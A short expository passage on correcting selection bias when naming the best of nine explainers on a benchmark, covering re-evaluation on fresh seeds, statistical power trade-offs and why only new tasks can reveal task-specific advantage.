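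The simplest remedy is to run fresh seeds after choosing the winner. The researcher chooses A using the first five seeds, then trains five new models and applies A and its rivals to them. The new scores played no part in the selection, so A's new mean is unbiased, and ordinary one-sided tests are valid because A was named in advance. If A beats all eight rivals at the 0.05 level on the new seeds, the researcher can call it the best without further correction. Reporting only the new mean also matters, because averaging it with the old one would restore half of the bias.

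Testing only on fresh seeds can be less powerful than testing on all the seeds. With only two explainers, a two-sided test on all ten seeds detects a difference of one standard deviation nearly 80% of the time, while a one-sided test on the five new seeds detects it 42% of the time. A researcher could therefore use all ten seeds to test for a difference and the new ones to estimate A's score. But if A won because the benchmark's seven tasks happened to suit it, it would have the same advantage on the new seeds, and only testing on new tasks could reveal this.
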